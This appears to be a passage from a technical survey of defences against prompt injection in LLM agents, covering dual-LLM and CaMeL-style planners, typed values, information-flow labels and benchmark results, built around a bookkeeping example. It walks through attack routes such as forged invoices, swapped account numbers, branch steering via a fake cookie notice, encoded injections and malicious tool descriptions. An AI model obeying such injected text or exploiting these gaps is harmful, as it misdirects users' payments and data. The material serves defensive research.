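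A test also misses effects that occur after it ends. An agent could set up a recurring payment that starts next month, or write code that runs only after the agent has finished. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that such a step may look safe when their system checks it.

Meanwhile, other people keep working on the live system. Before it commits, Cordon compares the staged files and their targets with its records, but it doesn't check the bank, where a colleague may have just paid the caterer by hand. AgentBouncer has a related weakness in its cache. If it has allowed a script to run and an attacker then rewrites the script, the cached decision still lets the new version start, though harmful operations inside it would normally trigger new checks.

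Committing an action can also go wrong. If the software crashes just after sending a payment, it may have no record of whether the bank received it. Cordon resends the payment only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records what it was trying to do and leaves the payment for someone to investigate.

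## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans

Simulation and isolated execution check a tool call after the agent has read the text that might have misled it. Separation gives that text to a proxy model without tools, but if the task is to pay an invoice, the amount and account number still have to get from the proxy model to `send_payment`.

### From two models to a program

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed this split in April 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email summary. The proxy model writes the summary and stores it under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can then have `$email-summary-1` displayed to the user without reading the summary.

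The names work because ordinary software sits between the planner and the tools. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a planner of this kind:

1. A tool returns a value, and the software stores it in memory under a new name, such as `x1`.
2. The planner's context receives only the name.
3. The planner writes its next tool call with `x1` as an argument.
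4. The software looks up `x1`, puts the real value into the call and runs the tool.

The software can also restrict the planner's output so that it can only write names that exist.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in the pattern that Willison says he had not known about. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner has the proxy model find the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the proxy model may return the attacker's address instead. The planner receives the same variable name in either case, so it sends the document to whichever address the proxy model found.

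The DeepMind team's own system, CaMeL, extends the pattern. The planner writes its whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, including its calls to the tools and the proxy model. It also records which values came from which others, so that it can apply rules about where data may go.

### The bookkeeping request as a program

A planner that knew only the bookkeeping user's request and the tool descriptions might write the following program, in the style of CaMeL:

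```python
paid = []
for message in read_email(since="Monday"):
    if ask_proxy("Is there an invoice attached?", message, bool):
        text = read_file(message.attachment)
        invoice = ask_proxy("Find payee, amount, account", text, Invoice)
        send_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
        paid.append(invoice)
post_message("finance", format_list(paid))
```

The last argument of `ask_proxy` sets the form of the answer. `bool` allows only true or false, and `Invoice` is a record with three fields. The planner never sees the contents of `message`, `text` and `invoice`. It must be told beforehand that a message has a field called `attachment`, so developers have to document what each tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added such descriptions to every tool in their tests, as was done in the original CaMeL tests.

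In a week without an attack, the interpreter makes the same six tool calls as before, though it pays the printer before it opens the caterer's invoice. If the email demanding €4,800 arrives, the interpreter stores it in `message` and queries the proxy model to check whether an invoice is attached. The injected text may take over the proxy model completely, but that model has no payment tool, and none of its possible outputs sends €4,800 to the attacker. If it returns an order to pay €4,800, the interpreter rejects the output because it accepts only true or false. If it returns false, the program skips the email. If it returns true, the program tries to open an attachment and stops with an error if there is none.

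The attacker can have more success by attaching a forged invoice for €4,800, because the program pays every invoice it finds.

The message about the printer's new bank fails here only because of how the planner happened to write the program, which gives the proxy model the invoice file to search for the account number but not the covering email. Another sensible program might pass both to the proxy model, in case a supplier gives its bank details in the email, and the false account number could then get through. The program also pays the printer twice if the same invoice arrives on Monday and again on Thursday, because it doesn't compare invoice numbers. Someone can read the eight lines of code before they run and notice what is missing.

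### What an injection can't change

In software security, control-flow integrity means that a program can only follow paths that a policy allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt this idea to agents. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

Let $u$ be the user's request and $d$ the tool descriptions. The planner $\pi$ writes a program $P = \pi(u, d)$. Running it on untrusted data $e$ produces a sequence of tool calls, $P(e)$. If $E$ contains everything that the data could be, the possible sequences are

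$$T(P) = \{P(e) : e \in E\}.$$

An attacker controls part of $e$, but $e$ isn't an input to $\pi$, so the attacker can't influence $P$. They can affect which member of $T(P)$ occurs but can't add a new one. The bookkeeping program has no line that changes a password or forwards an email, so no email can make it do either.

This is a strong guarantee about which tools run, but $T(P)$ can still contain harmful sequences. The bookkeeping program has only one line that makes a payment, but that line is inside a loop, so $T(P)$ includes runs with three payments or thirty, to any account and for any amount. An injection can't add a new call to the program, but a forged invoice can make it repeat the payment call. Costa and colleagues found that, without rules about the data passed to tools, practical injection attacks remained possible against every planner they tested, including their own.

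### Steering a plan down one of its own branches

Suppose the user adds an instruction to pay overdue invoices at once and hold all others for approval. The planner writes a program with two branches, and the proxy model decides which one applies. A supplier who writes "overdue" on an invoice gets paid without approval. This happens even though the invoice contains no instruction and the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it.

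Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, named this branch steering. Untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing paths the agent takes. In their main example, an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It often has to close a cookie notice before it can use a website, so the plan includes a branch for that. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site.

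More complicated plans have more branches for attackers to target. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Their own plans for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to prepare for many screens it couldn't see.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, which measures how often such attacks work. Of the attacks that ordinary computer-use agents could run, 94.4% succeeded against an agent with no separation and 89.5% against a plain dual-LLM agent. Attacks that kept the approved action and destination and changed only a value, much like swapping the printer's account number, succeeded 96% of the time against both agents. These rates probably overstate the everyday danger, because the researchers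 chose attacks that exploit this weakness and counted a success whenever an action broke the limits set by their own defence, COBRA.

STEER-Bench includes a few attacks that try to introduce an action from outside the plan. Control-flow integrity should prevent these, but 89% of them succeeded against the dual-LLM agent, probably because a click has no fixed meaning. The plan can specify that the agent clicks a button, but the page determines whether that click opens a tab or transfers money. A call to `send_payment` always means a payment, so control-flow integrity is more useful for an agent with named tools.

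### Design patterns from June 2025

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six design patterns for agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

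| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little through tool results, but the agent can't react to them either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get their own document misjudged |
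| Dual LLM | The planner handles the proxy model's answers by name only | Make the proxy model return a false value |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Alter values, or steer a branch |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, but not the later answer directly |

Their map-reduce example is close to the bookkeeping case. An agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a malicious file that the model marks as an invoice, but the researchers point out that planting an actual invoice would achieve the same thing.

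*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (March 2025) describes a related design that divides the agent into a trusted part with privileged access tokens and an untrusted part with unprivileged ones. The design keeps the user's private data away from the part that reads outsiders' text, so a hijacked model has little to leak.

### Letting the planner read cleaned text

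CaMeL's planner receives no information from the data while its program runs. This is safe but restrictive, and other designs return some information to the planner. The least restrictive of them give the planner the tool's output after another model has cleaned it.

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a cleaner of this kind, which they call a tool-output firewall. For each tool call, a language model receives the user's task, the call's arguments and the output. It removes anything that looks like an injected instruction and passes the remaining text to the agent. A second firewall strips unnecessary private data from the arguments before the tool runs. The results below are for AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

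| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Output firewall | 67.7% | 69.2% | 0.02% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The figures for CaMeL come from its own developers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't reproduce them. The 53.6% has a margin of about ten points either way. Even so, CaMeL clearly loses a good deal of utility when nobody is attacking. Its utility hardly changes under attack, which fits a design where injected text can't alter the plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems and found that the strongest models generally lost less utility.

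In these results, the output firewall let through almost no attacks and had about 14 points more utility than CaMeL, but the attack was one of AgentDojo's fixed texts. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried to beat their own firewall, they got an injection through by encoding it in an unusual way, and the agent carried it out. The cleaner is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it just as they would the agent. Willison objects to such defences because 99% is a failing grade in application security, since attackers look for the remaining 1%.

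Bhagwatkar and colleagues are just as critical of the benchmark. In some AgentDojo cases, the injected text overwrites the bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it resists the attack. One check requires a recipient's inbox to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and then another fails. Repairing faults like these raised GPT-4o's utility from 60.9% to 72.2% under a different attack. Faulty scoring may therefore account for some of the utility that defences appear to lose under attack.

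### Letting the planner read typed values

A stricter design lets the planner read an answer only if it is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that such a value can't contain an instruction because it has no room for free text. The developer writes the list, so an attacker can pick an option but can't add one.

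They built three agents this way. A shopping agent uses product reviews, which anyone can write. Its proxy model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the planner works with the median scores. A scheduling agent receives proposed meeting times as choices from a fixed set of slots, and a variable name stands in for the meeting's description. The third agent fixes software bugs. Its planner receives the type of bug, the number of each suspect file and the lines to look at, but never the bug report itself.

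| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, typed values | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because scores and time slots contain nearly all the information they need. Bug reports are harder to reduce to numbers, and the third agent solved about a third fewer problems. Jacob and colleagues also needed a good deal of trial and error to find a set of values that worked for it.

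The zeros apply only to injected instructions. A reviewer can still lower a product's score with a convincing but false complaint, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their threat model. Taking the median helps against a single false review, but not if the attacker writes most of the reviews.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to web pages and adds dates to the permitted types. The proxy model may reason in writing before it answers, but the software discards the reasoning and passes the answer to the planner only if it has the right type. Otherwise, an injection could reach the planner inside an explanation of why the answer is "no".

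### Short hints and bare references

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, allow free text but limit its length. Their proxy model sees the untrusted data and the planner's history, and it sends a short hint about what to do next. The aim is for the planner to act much as an unprotected agent would:

$$\min_{H}\ \mathcal{D}\big(\pi_s(T, H, I),\ \pi(T, U, I)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Budget}(H) \le b.$$

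$T$ is the trusted information, $U$ the untrusted data, $I$ the history and $H$ the hint. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the planner's action is from that of the unprotected agent, and $b$ is the length limit. Hu and colleagues ask the proxy model for a suitable hint instead of solving this formula. They cut or block any hint that is too long and run a detector for injected instructions over the rest.

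Read literally, the formula rewards the planner for following a successful injection in the data, because the unprotected agent would follow it too. The safety therefore has to come from the limit and the detector. Hu and colleagues argue that this is enough because attacks on the strongest models now tend to need long texts. That may well be true of instructions that try to override the user's request, but a false fact can be much shorter. For example, a new account number for the printer would fit into a brief hint.

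A planner that receives only references gets the least information, which also helps with privacy, as Willison notes. The company that hosts the planner never receives the invoices. A smaller proxy model might read them on the user's own computer, since reading an invoice is easier than writing a program. The planner can still prepare for different values without seeing them. For example, it could add a line to the bookkeeping program that asks the user before any payment over €1,000, and the interpreter would make the comparison.

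### Upper bounds on influence

Information theory gives a way to compare these designs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the standard formula for a channel without noise, which can carry at most

$$C = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$$

bits per message, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of messages that can come out of it. A yes or no has two possible values and carries at most 1 bit. For free text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is

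$$\log_2\left(50{,}000^{100}\right) = 100 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 1{,}560 \text{ bits}.$$

| What the planner receives | Possible messages | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A reference chosen in advance | 1 | 0 bits |
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text | $50{,}000^{100}$ | about 1,560 bits |

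These limits apply to a single message, and they add up. If the planner receives forty yes-or-no answers in a week, an attacker who controls all of them can send it up to 40 bits. A whole number without a maximum can carry an unlimited number of bits. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of their lists because a long enough series of numbers could encode text for the planner to decode.

The number of bits in a value doesn't show how dangerous it is. A 64-bit integer can carry about as much information as four tokens of text, but a planner is much less likely to treat the integer as an instruction. Even a single bit can be enough to cause a financial loss. If the answer to "is this invoice overdue?" decides whether €4,800 is paid without approval, an attacker can trigger the payment by making the answer yes.

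The bounds also apply only to what the planner receives. An 18-digit account number has $10^{18}$ possible values, or about 60 bits. When the planner handles the number by reference, it receives none of those bits, but the full number still reaches the bank.

### What the guarantee assumes

Control-flow integrity depends on the user's request being trustworthy, but an honest user can accidentally include untrusted text in it. If someone pastes a supplier's email into the request and asks the agent to deal with it, the planner directly reads any malicious instructions the email contains. The same can happen when the request comes from another agent that has copied an outsider's text into it.

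The planner also reads the tool descriptions before it writes the program. Costa and colleagues assume that these are trustworthy, which is reasonable when a company writes its own tools but riskier when the tools come from other people's servers through MCP. Zingrillo and colleagues describe servers that hide instructions in a description, imitate an approved tool or change a tool after the user has approved it. Their defence has the user approve each description, stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it and stops if the description changes. It does not catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

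Finally, the interpreter has to work correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a known gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks the origin of values. Suppose a program sets `known_supplier` to true, then changes it to false if the invoice comes from a new company. If the company isn't new, the variable stays true, and the interpreter may still label it as trusted although its value depends on the invoice. A rule that relies on the label could then allow a payment it should block. The gap doesn't break control-flow integrity for a single agent, because the program stays the same.

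CaMeL also retries after failures. Whether a run fails can depend on data that should stay hidden, so retries can gradually reveal some of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid this in their own version by not retrying, but in the bookkeeping case, one unreadable attachment could then leave the rest of the week's invoices unpaid.

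## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A fixed plan limits which tools the bookkeeping agent can call but not the values it passes to them, so a forged invoice can still cause the agent to send an expected payment to the attacker's account.

Preventing this takes a rule about values, for example that the agent may pay only into accounts from the company's own supplier register. The digits don't show whether an account number is forged, so the software needs a record of where the number came from. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to every value, and refuses tool calls whose labels break a policy. The method is much older than language models, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning for it.

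### Labels for trust and secrecy

An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced a value. A confidentiality label shows who may read it. The simplest scheme has two levels of each: trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. Costa and colleagues also allow a list of permitted readers in place of public and secret, which suits a company where different people may see different files. The bookkeeping company might choose these labels:

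| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The printer's entry in the supplier register | Trusted | Owner, finance team, bank, printer |
| The printer's invoice | Untrusted | Owner, finance team, bank, printer |
| The payroll file | Trusted | Owner, finance team |

When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. If $i$ is a value's integrity and $R$ its set of permitted readers, then

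$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\ R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is trusted only if both $i_1$ and $i_2$ are. Suppose the agent writes a payment reference that contains the printer's invoice number and a remark from the payroll file. The reference is untrusted, because the invoice is, and only the owner and the finance team may read it, because only they may read the payroll file.

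A tool's output gets the combined labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads. A language model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its context. This is cautious, since most of the context may not have affected the answer, but nobody can reliably tell which parts did.

### Checking a payment

Just before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with the company's policies. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. An action with serious consequences may run only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

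The reference on a payment appears on the printer's bank statement, so the bank and the printer can both read it. Neither is allowed to read the payroll file, so the software refuses the payment if its reference contains the payroll remark. A reference with only the invoice number passes this check.

The integrity check blocks the forged account number, whether it arrives in an invoice or a covering email, because both are untrusted. It also blocks the printer's real account number if that comes from the invoice. The amount comes from the invoice too, so the basic policy would block every payment. The company needs a finer rule, such as requiring a trusted account number but accepting an untrusted amount of up to €2,000. Costa and colleagues make a similar distinction for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search.

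The supplier register can provide a trusted account number, but if the program searches it using the payee's name from the invoice, the result is untrusted because the argument is untrusted. That label is correct, since whoever wrote the invoice has chosen which supplier gets paid, though only from the accounts in the register. With 64 suppliers, this choice carries at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. The company may decide to accept that, in which case it would have to relabel the result as trusted, a step known as endorsement. If the user had named the printer and the caterer in the request, the lookup would have had trusted arguments and needed no endorsement.

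These labels don't help with the duplicate payment, because the printer's second email leads to a payment of the same genuine amount to the same registered account, with the same labels as the first.

### Hiding values in FIDES

In an ordinary agent, one supplier's email is enough to make the whole context untrusted, and every later call inherits that label. Costa and colleagues designed a planner, FIDES, that avoids this by hiding only the values that would change the context's label:

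1. A tool returns its output with a label on each field.
2. The software compares each label with the label of the planner's context.
3. Fields that wouldn't make the context's label stricter stay visible. The software replaces the others with variable names, as in the planner described in the previous section.
4. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the software checks the hidden value's own label against the policies.

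The planner can therefore see the dates and amounts in a list of bank transactions but not the subject lines, which outsiders write. It can have the proxy model answer a question about a hidden value, and the answer goes into another variable with the combined label. It can also inspect a variable directly, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which may block later calls.

FIDES can also include the type of a value in its label, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no differently from untrusted text. For example, the proxy model might answer yes when asked whether an email contains a meeting request, and the policy might let the planner read that answer and create a calendar entry. This is an exception to the basic integrity policy, and the published tests did not use it.

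Those tests used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. Costa and colleagues corrected the scores by hand where they thought AgentDojo had misjudged an attack. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against either agent with policies on. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This made the labels unusually favourable to the defence, because a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

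The planner can also reason badly when the labels are correct. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner couldn't see the transactions' subject lines, decided that a large amount was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no policy because the planner had used only trusted values.

### What FIDES guarantees

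Costa and colleagues show that the label tracking behind FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ be all the data that the tools can reach, and let $d_2$ be another version that agrees with it on everything public, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. The tool calls in a run change the data by some function $g$. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

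If the same calls ran on different secrets, the public data would come out the same.

The property doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. For example, an agent might post "all invoices paid" on a public page only if the company's balance is above €5,000. The message contains no secret, but readers can infer something about the balance from its appearance. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read a secret. They also leave out clues from timing and message length, and they assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which language models usually don't.

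The formula treats the arguments of each call as fixed, so read literally, it doesn't cover a balance that the agent reads and then retypes into a message. Label tracking does cover this case, because the message inherits the context's label.

### Noninterference

A stronger property, noninterference, also covers the agent's choices. It requires that changing only the secrets has no effect on anything public, including which public messages the agent sends. For integrity, it requires that changing only the untrusted data has no effect on anything labelled trusted. An email to the bookkeeping agent, for example, would be unable to affect any value that the software labels as trusted.

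*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its basic operations include sending a prompt to a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model has written. Every value and every conversation has a label. The interpreter also tracks the label of the condition that led to the current line of code. If a program tries to add to a public conversation while inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it.

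Language models choose their outputs at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that a run ends with the visible result $q$, and let $\nu(q)$ be the same probability after the hidden inputs change. Either may add up to less than 1, since some runs never finish, including those that a policy stops. The theorem guarantees that there is a function $\omega$ with

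$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \nu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

It follows that the two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than the average probability of not finishing:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \ \le\ \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2},$$

where $\text{div}$ is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If 10% of runs fail to finish in both cases, the difference is at most 0.1. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical.

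### What LLMbda adds

The guarantee for FIDES applies to one agent loop, whereas the LLMbda theorem applies to every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a proof checker. The interpreter that runs the agents is written in Lean too, and the proofs are about that interpreter, so the real software is less likely to differ from the version on paper.

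Garby and colleagues found this risk in CaMeL, whose interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a piece of text. The interpreter also has the gap described in the previous section, where a variable keeps its trusted label because the program skipped the line that would have changed it.

In LLMbda, a program can treat an untrusted value as trusted only by using an explicit `endorse` instruction, so a reviewer can find every place where the program makes an exception. A further theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsing does weaken integrity, and the language doesn't prevent a careless planner from endorsing everything.

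Retrying a failed program is also harder when the labels are strict, because an error message may depend on untrusted data and the corrected program would then be untrusted too. Randori, an agent the team built in LLMbda, first practises on an artificial set of accounts and files. The simulated tools' replies are trustworthy, so the planner can read the errors and fix its code. Randori then runs the finished program on the real data. This uses simulation to help keep data separate from planning. But the practice runs don't reveal policy violations, so a program can succeed in them and still fail on the real accounts.

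### CaMeL with its policies off and on

Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. The table shows how many of the 48 runs without attacks succeeded.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, no endorsement | – | 26 |

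Most of these figures have margins of more than 20 percentage points either way, because there are only 16 different tasks, so they don't show whether Randori is better than CaMeL without policies. The drop when CaMeL's policies are turned on is more convincing, since it is large for both models and the tasks are the same.

With policies off, 5 attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked CaMeL runs that the team could score. With policies on, none succeeded in 588 runs. So the policies prevented only a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But this benchmark barely tests the policies. In 97 of its 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, and a fixed plan is usually enough to prevent that. Attacks that put false account numbers into expected payments would test the policies much better.

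### How labels block ordinary work

Costa and colleagues measured the same trade-off for FIDES. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

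Hiding values restored some of the lost task completion. With policies on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many of the tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

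The losses follow from how labels combine. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the label of a run after $n$ tool outputs as

$$L_n = L_0 \wedge a_1 \wedge a_2 \wedge \dots \wedge a_n,$$

where $L_0$ is the starting label, $a_i$ is the label of output $i$, and $\wedge$ keeps the lower level of trust and only the readers that both labels permit. The label can therefore stay the same or become stricter, but never relax. If the bookkeeping agent reads a supplier's email to answer a question about delivery dates, its context becomes untrusted. If the user then asks it to pay the caterer's registered account, the policy blocks the payment even though the email had nothing to do with the caterer. Reading more trusted documents won't help. A new session would have a clean label, but the agent would lose everything it had learned in the old one.

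### Recovering from a blocked call

APPA gives an agent several ways to continue after a block. The simplest is permission for one exact call. A fixed rule, a person or another model can approve the payment to the caterer, within limits the operator has set. The approval doesn't change the context's label, so the next payment needs its own approval. The operator can also register a program that cleans a value, for example by removing personal details, and specify what label the cleaned version gets.

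APPA can also avoid the problem by letting the agent read the email in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, so the agent can't use it to escape restrictions that already apply. The agent returns a form with fixed fields, such as a delivery date and a yes-or-no answer, and the software discards the rest of the branch. The form still depends on the email, and an attacker who has taken over the branch can fill it with false values. The main conversation therefore keeps its label only if the operator has decided to trust values in that form. Discarding the branch doesn't undo any tool calls made inside it.

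Before making a call, APPA works out the label that the run would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because checking only the current label would let the email go out before the run was labelled confidential. APPA also keeps a log of completed actions that policies can refer to. A policy that allowed only one payment per invoice could stop the duplicate payment to the printer. But if a payment went through and the bank's confirmation never arrived, the log would not include that payment.

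Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks from the existing benchmark AgentThreatBench and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents completed 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench runs and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp runs, depending on the model and prompt. On Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies, while attacks still failed. The agents therefore seem to need these recovery routes to complete many of the tasks.

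The same paper reports far worse results for two versions of FIDES on Bench-Corp. They completed 36% to 46% of runs and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues set up those versions themselves, without some of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as requiring an exact recipient or allowing a payment only once, so the comparison mostly shows that labels are no better than the policies that use them.

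In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) take the final decision away from the agent software. A gateway stores protected data and gives the planner a reference and a short summary. When the planner proposes a payment, a policy engine checks the complete request and ties its approval to the request's cryptographic fingerprint. A separate executor, the only component that can reach the bank, recomputes the fingerprint before it pays. If anyone has changed the account number since the approval, the fingerprints won't match and the payment fails. After a refusal, the planner receives a standard hint, such as to save a draft and request approval.

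The summary is convenient but weakens the separation, because it can include up to 512 characters of text from each field. That may be enough for an injected instruction, although the gateway removes some suspicious markers. SecureClaw therefore relies on the policy engine to reject whatever a hijacked planner proposes. If the policy allows payments to any account, the engine can approve a payment to the attacker's account, and the executor will make it. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a policy may be too coarse to catch the wrong recipient.

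In its developers' tests with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%, or 4 cases in 629. Utility without attacks fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. The model is old and the tests used AgentDojo's own attacks, so the results are little evidence of how well SecureClaw would stop attacks designed to pass its policy.

### False claims within the expected task

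In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) study "task tampering", attacks that leave the user's task in place but change its outcome. In one case, an agent has to settle a buyer's refund claim. The order record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false reason for refunding $1,074.99. The buyer doesn't have to phrase it as a command, and may state the higher figure, invent a rule about repair costs or claim that the system can't process a smaller amount.

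They count text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whatever its wording. The buyer can say what is wrong with the item but can't set the refund. If the bookkeeping user has said that account numbers come from the supplier register, an email with a new account number for the printer is an attack under this definition. An invoice from the real printer for work it never did would be misinformation instead, since invoicing for its work is the printer's role. The company could detect that only by checking with someone who knew what the printer had delivered.

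The benchmark has 90 cases from company offices, software projects and online marketplaces. In each, the user specifies which source should settle the disputed decision, so the agent has a fair chance of getting it right. The table gives averages over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% |
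| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool output | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Limits tools and arguments by written rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Checks whether the evidence supports a call | 9.8% | 78.9% |
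| CaMeL | Fixed plan, labels and policies | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely reduced the attacks because the harmful calls used tools that the task needed. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, it blocked 5 of 64 harmful calls with one and 3 of 52 with the other. DRIFT's isolator did better, but mainly against text that looked like an instruction. It cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

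CaMeL let the fewest attacks through (1.3%), but it completed only about one task in eight even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies for their benchmark and required important arguments, such as recipients and amounts, to come from trusted fields. The low completion rate may have the same cause as the blocked bookkeeping payments, where a legitimate amount comes from an untrusted invoice. An agent that finishes so few tasks has fewer chances to pay a wrong refund, so the low attack rate doesn't show that CaMeL can do the work safely.

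They recommend accepting each important argument only from a source with authority to set it, which requires more detail than a single trusted or untrusted label. The bookkeeping company might accept amounts from invoices, account numbers from the register and payment dates from the user. For the refund, the amount would come from the order record, whatever the buyer had written.

### What a refusal reveals

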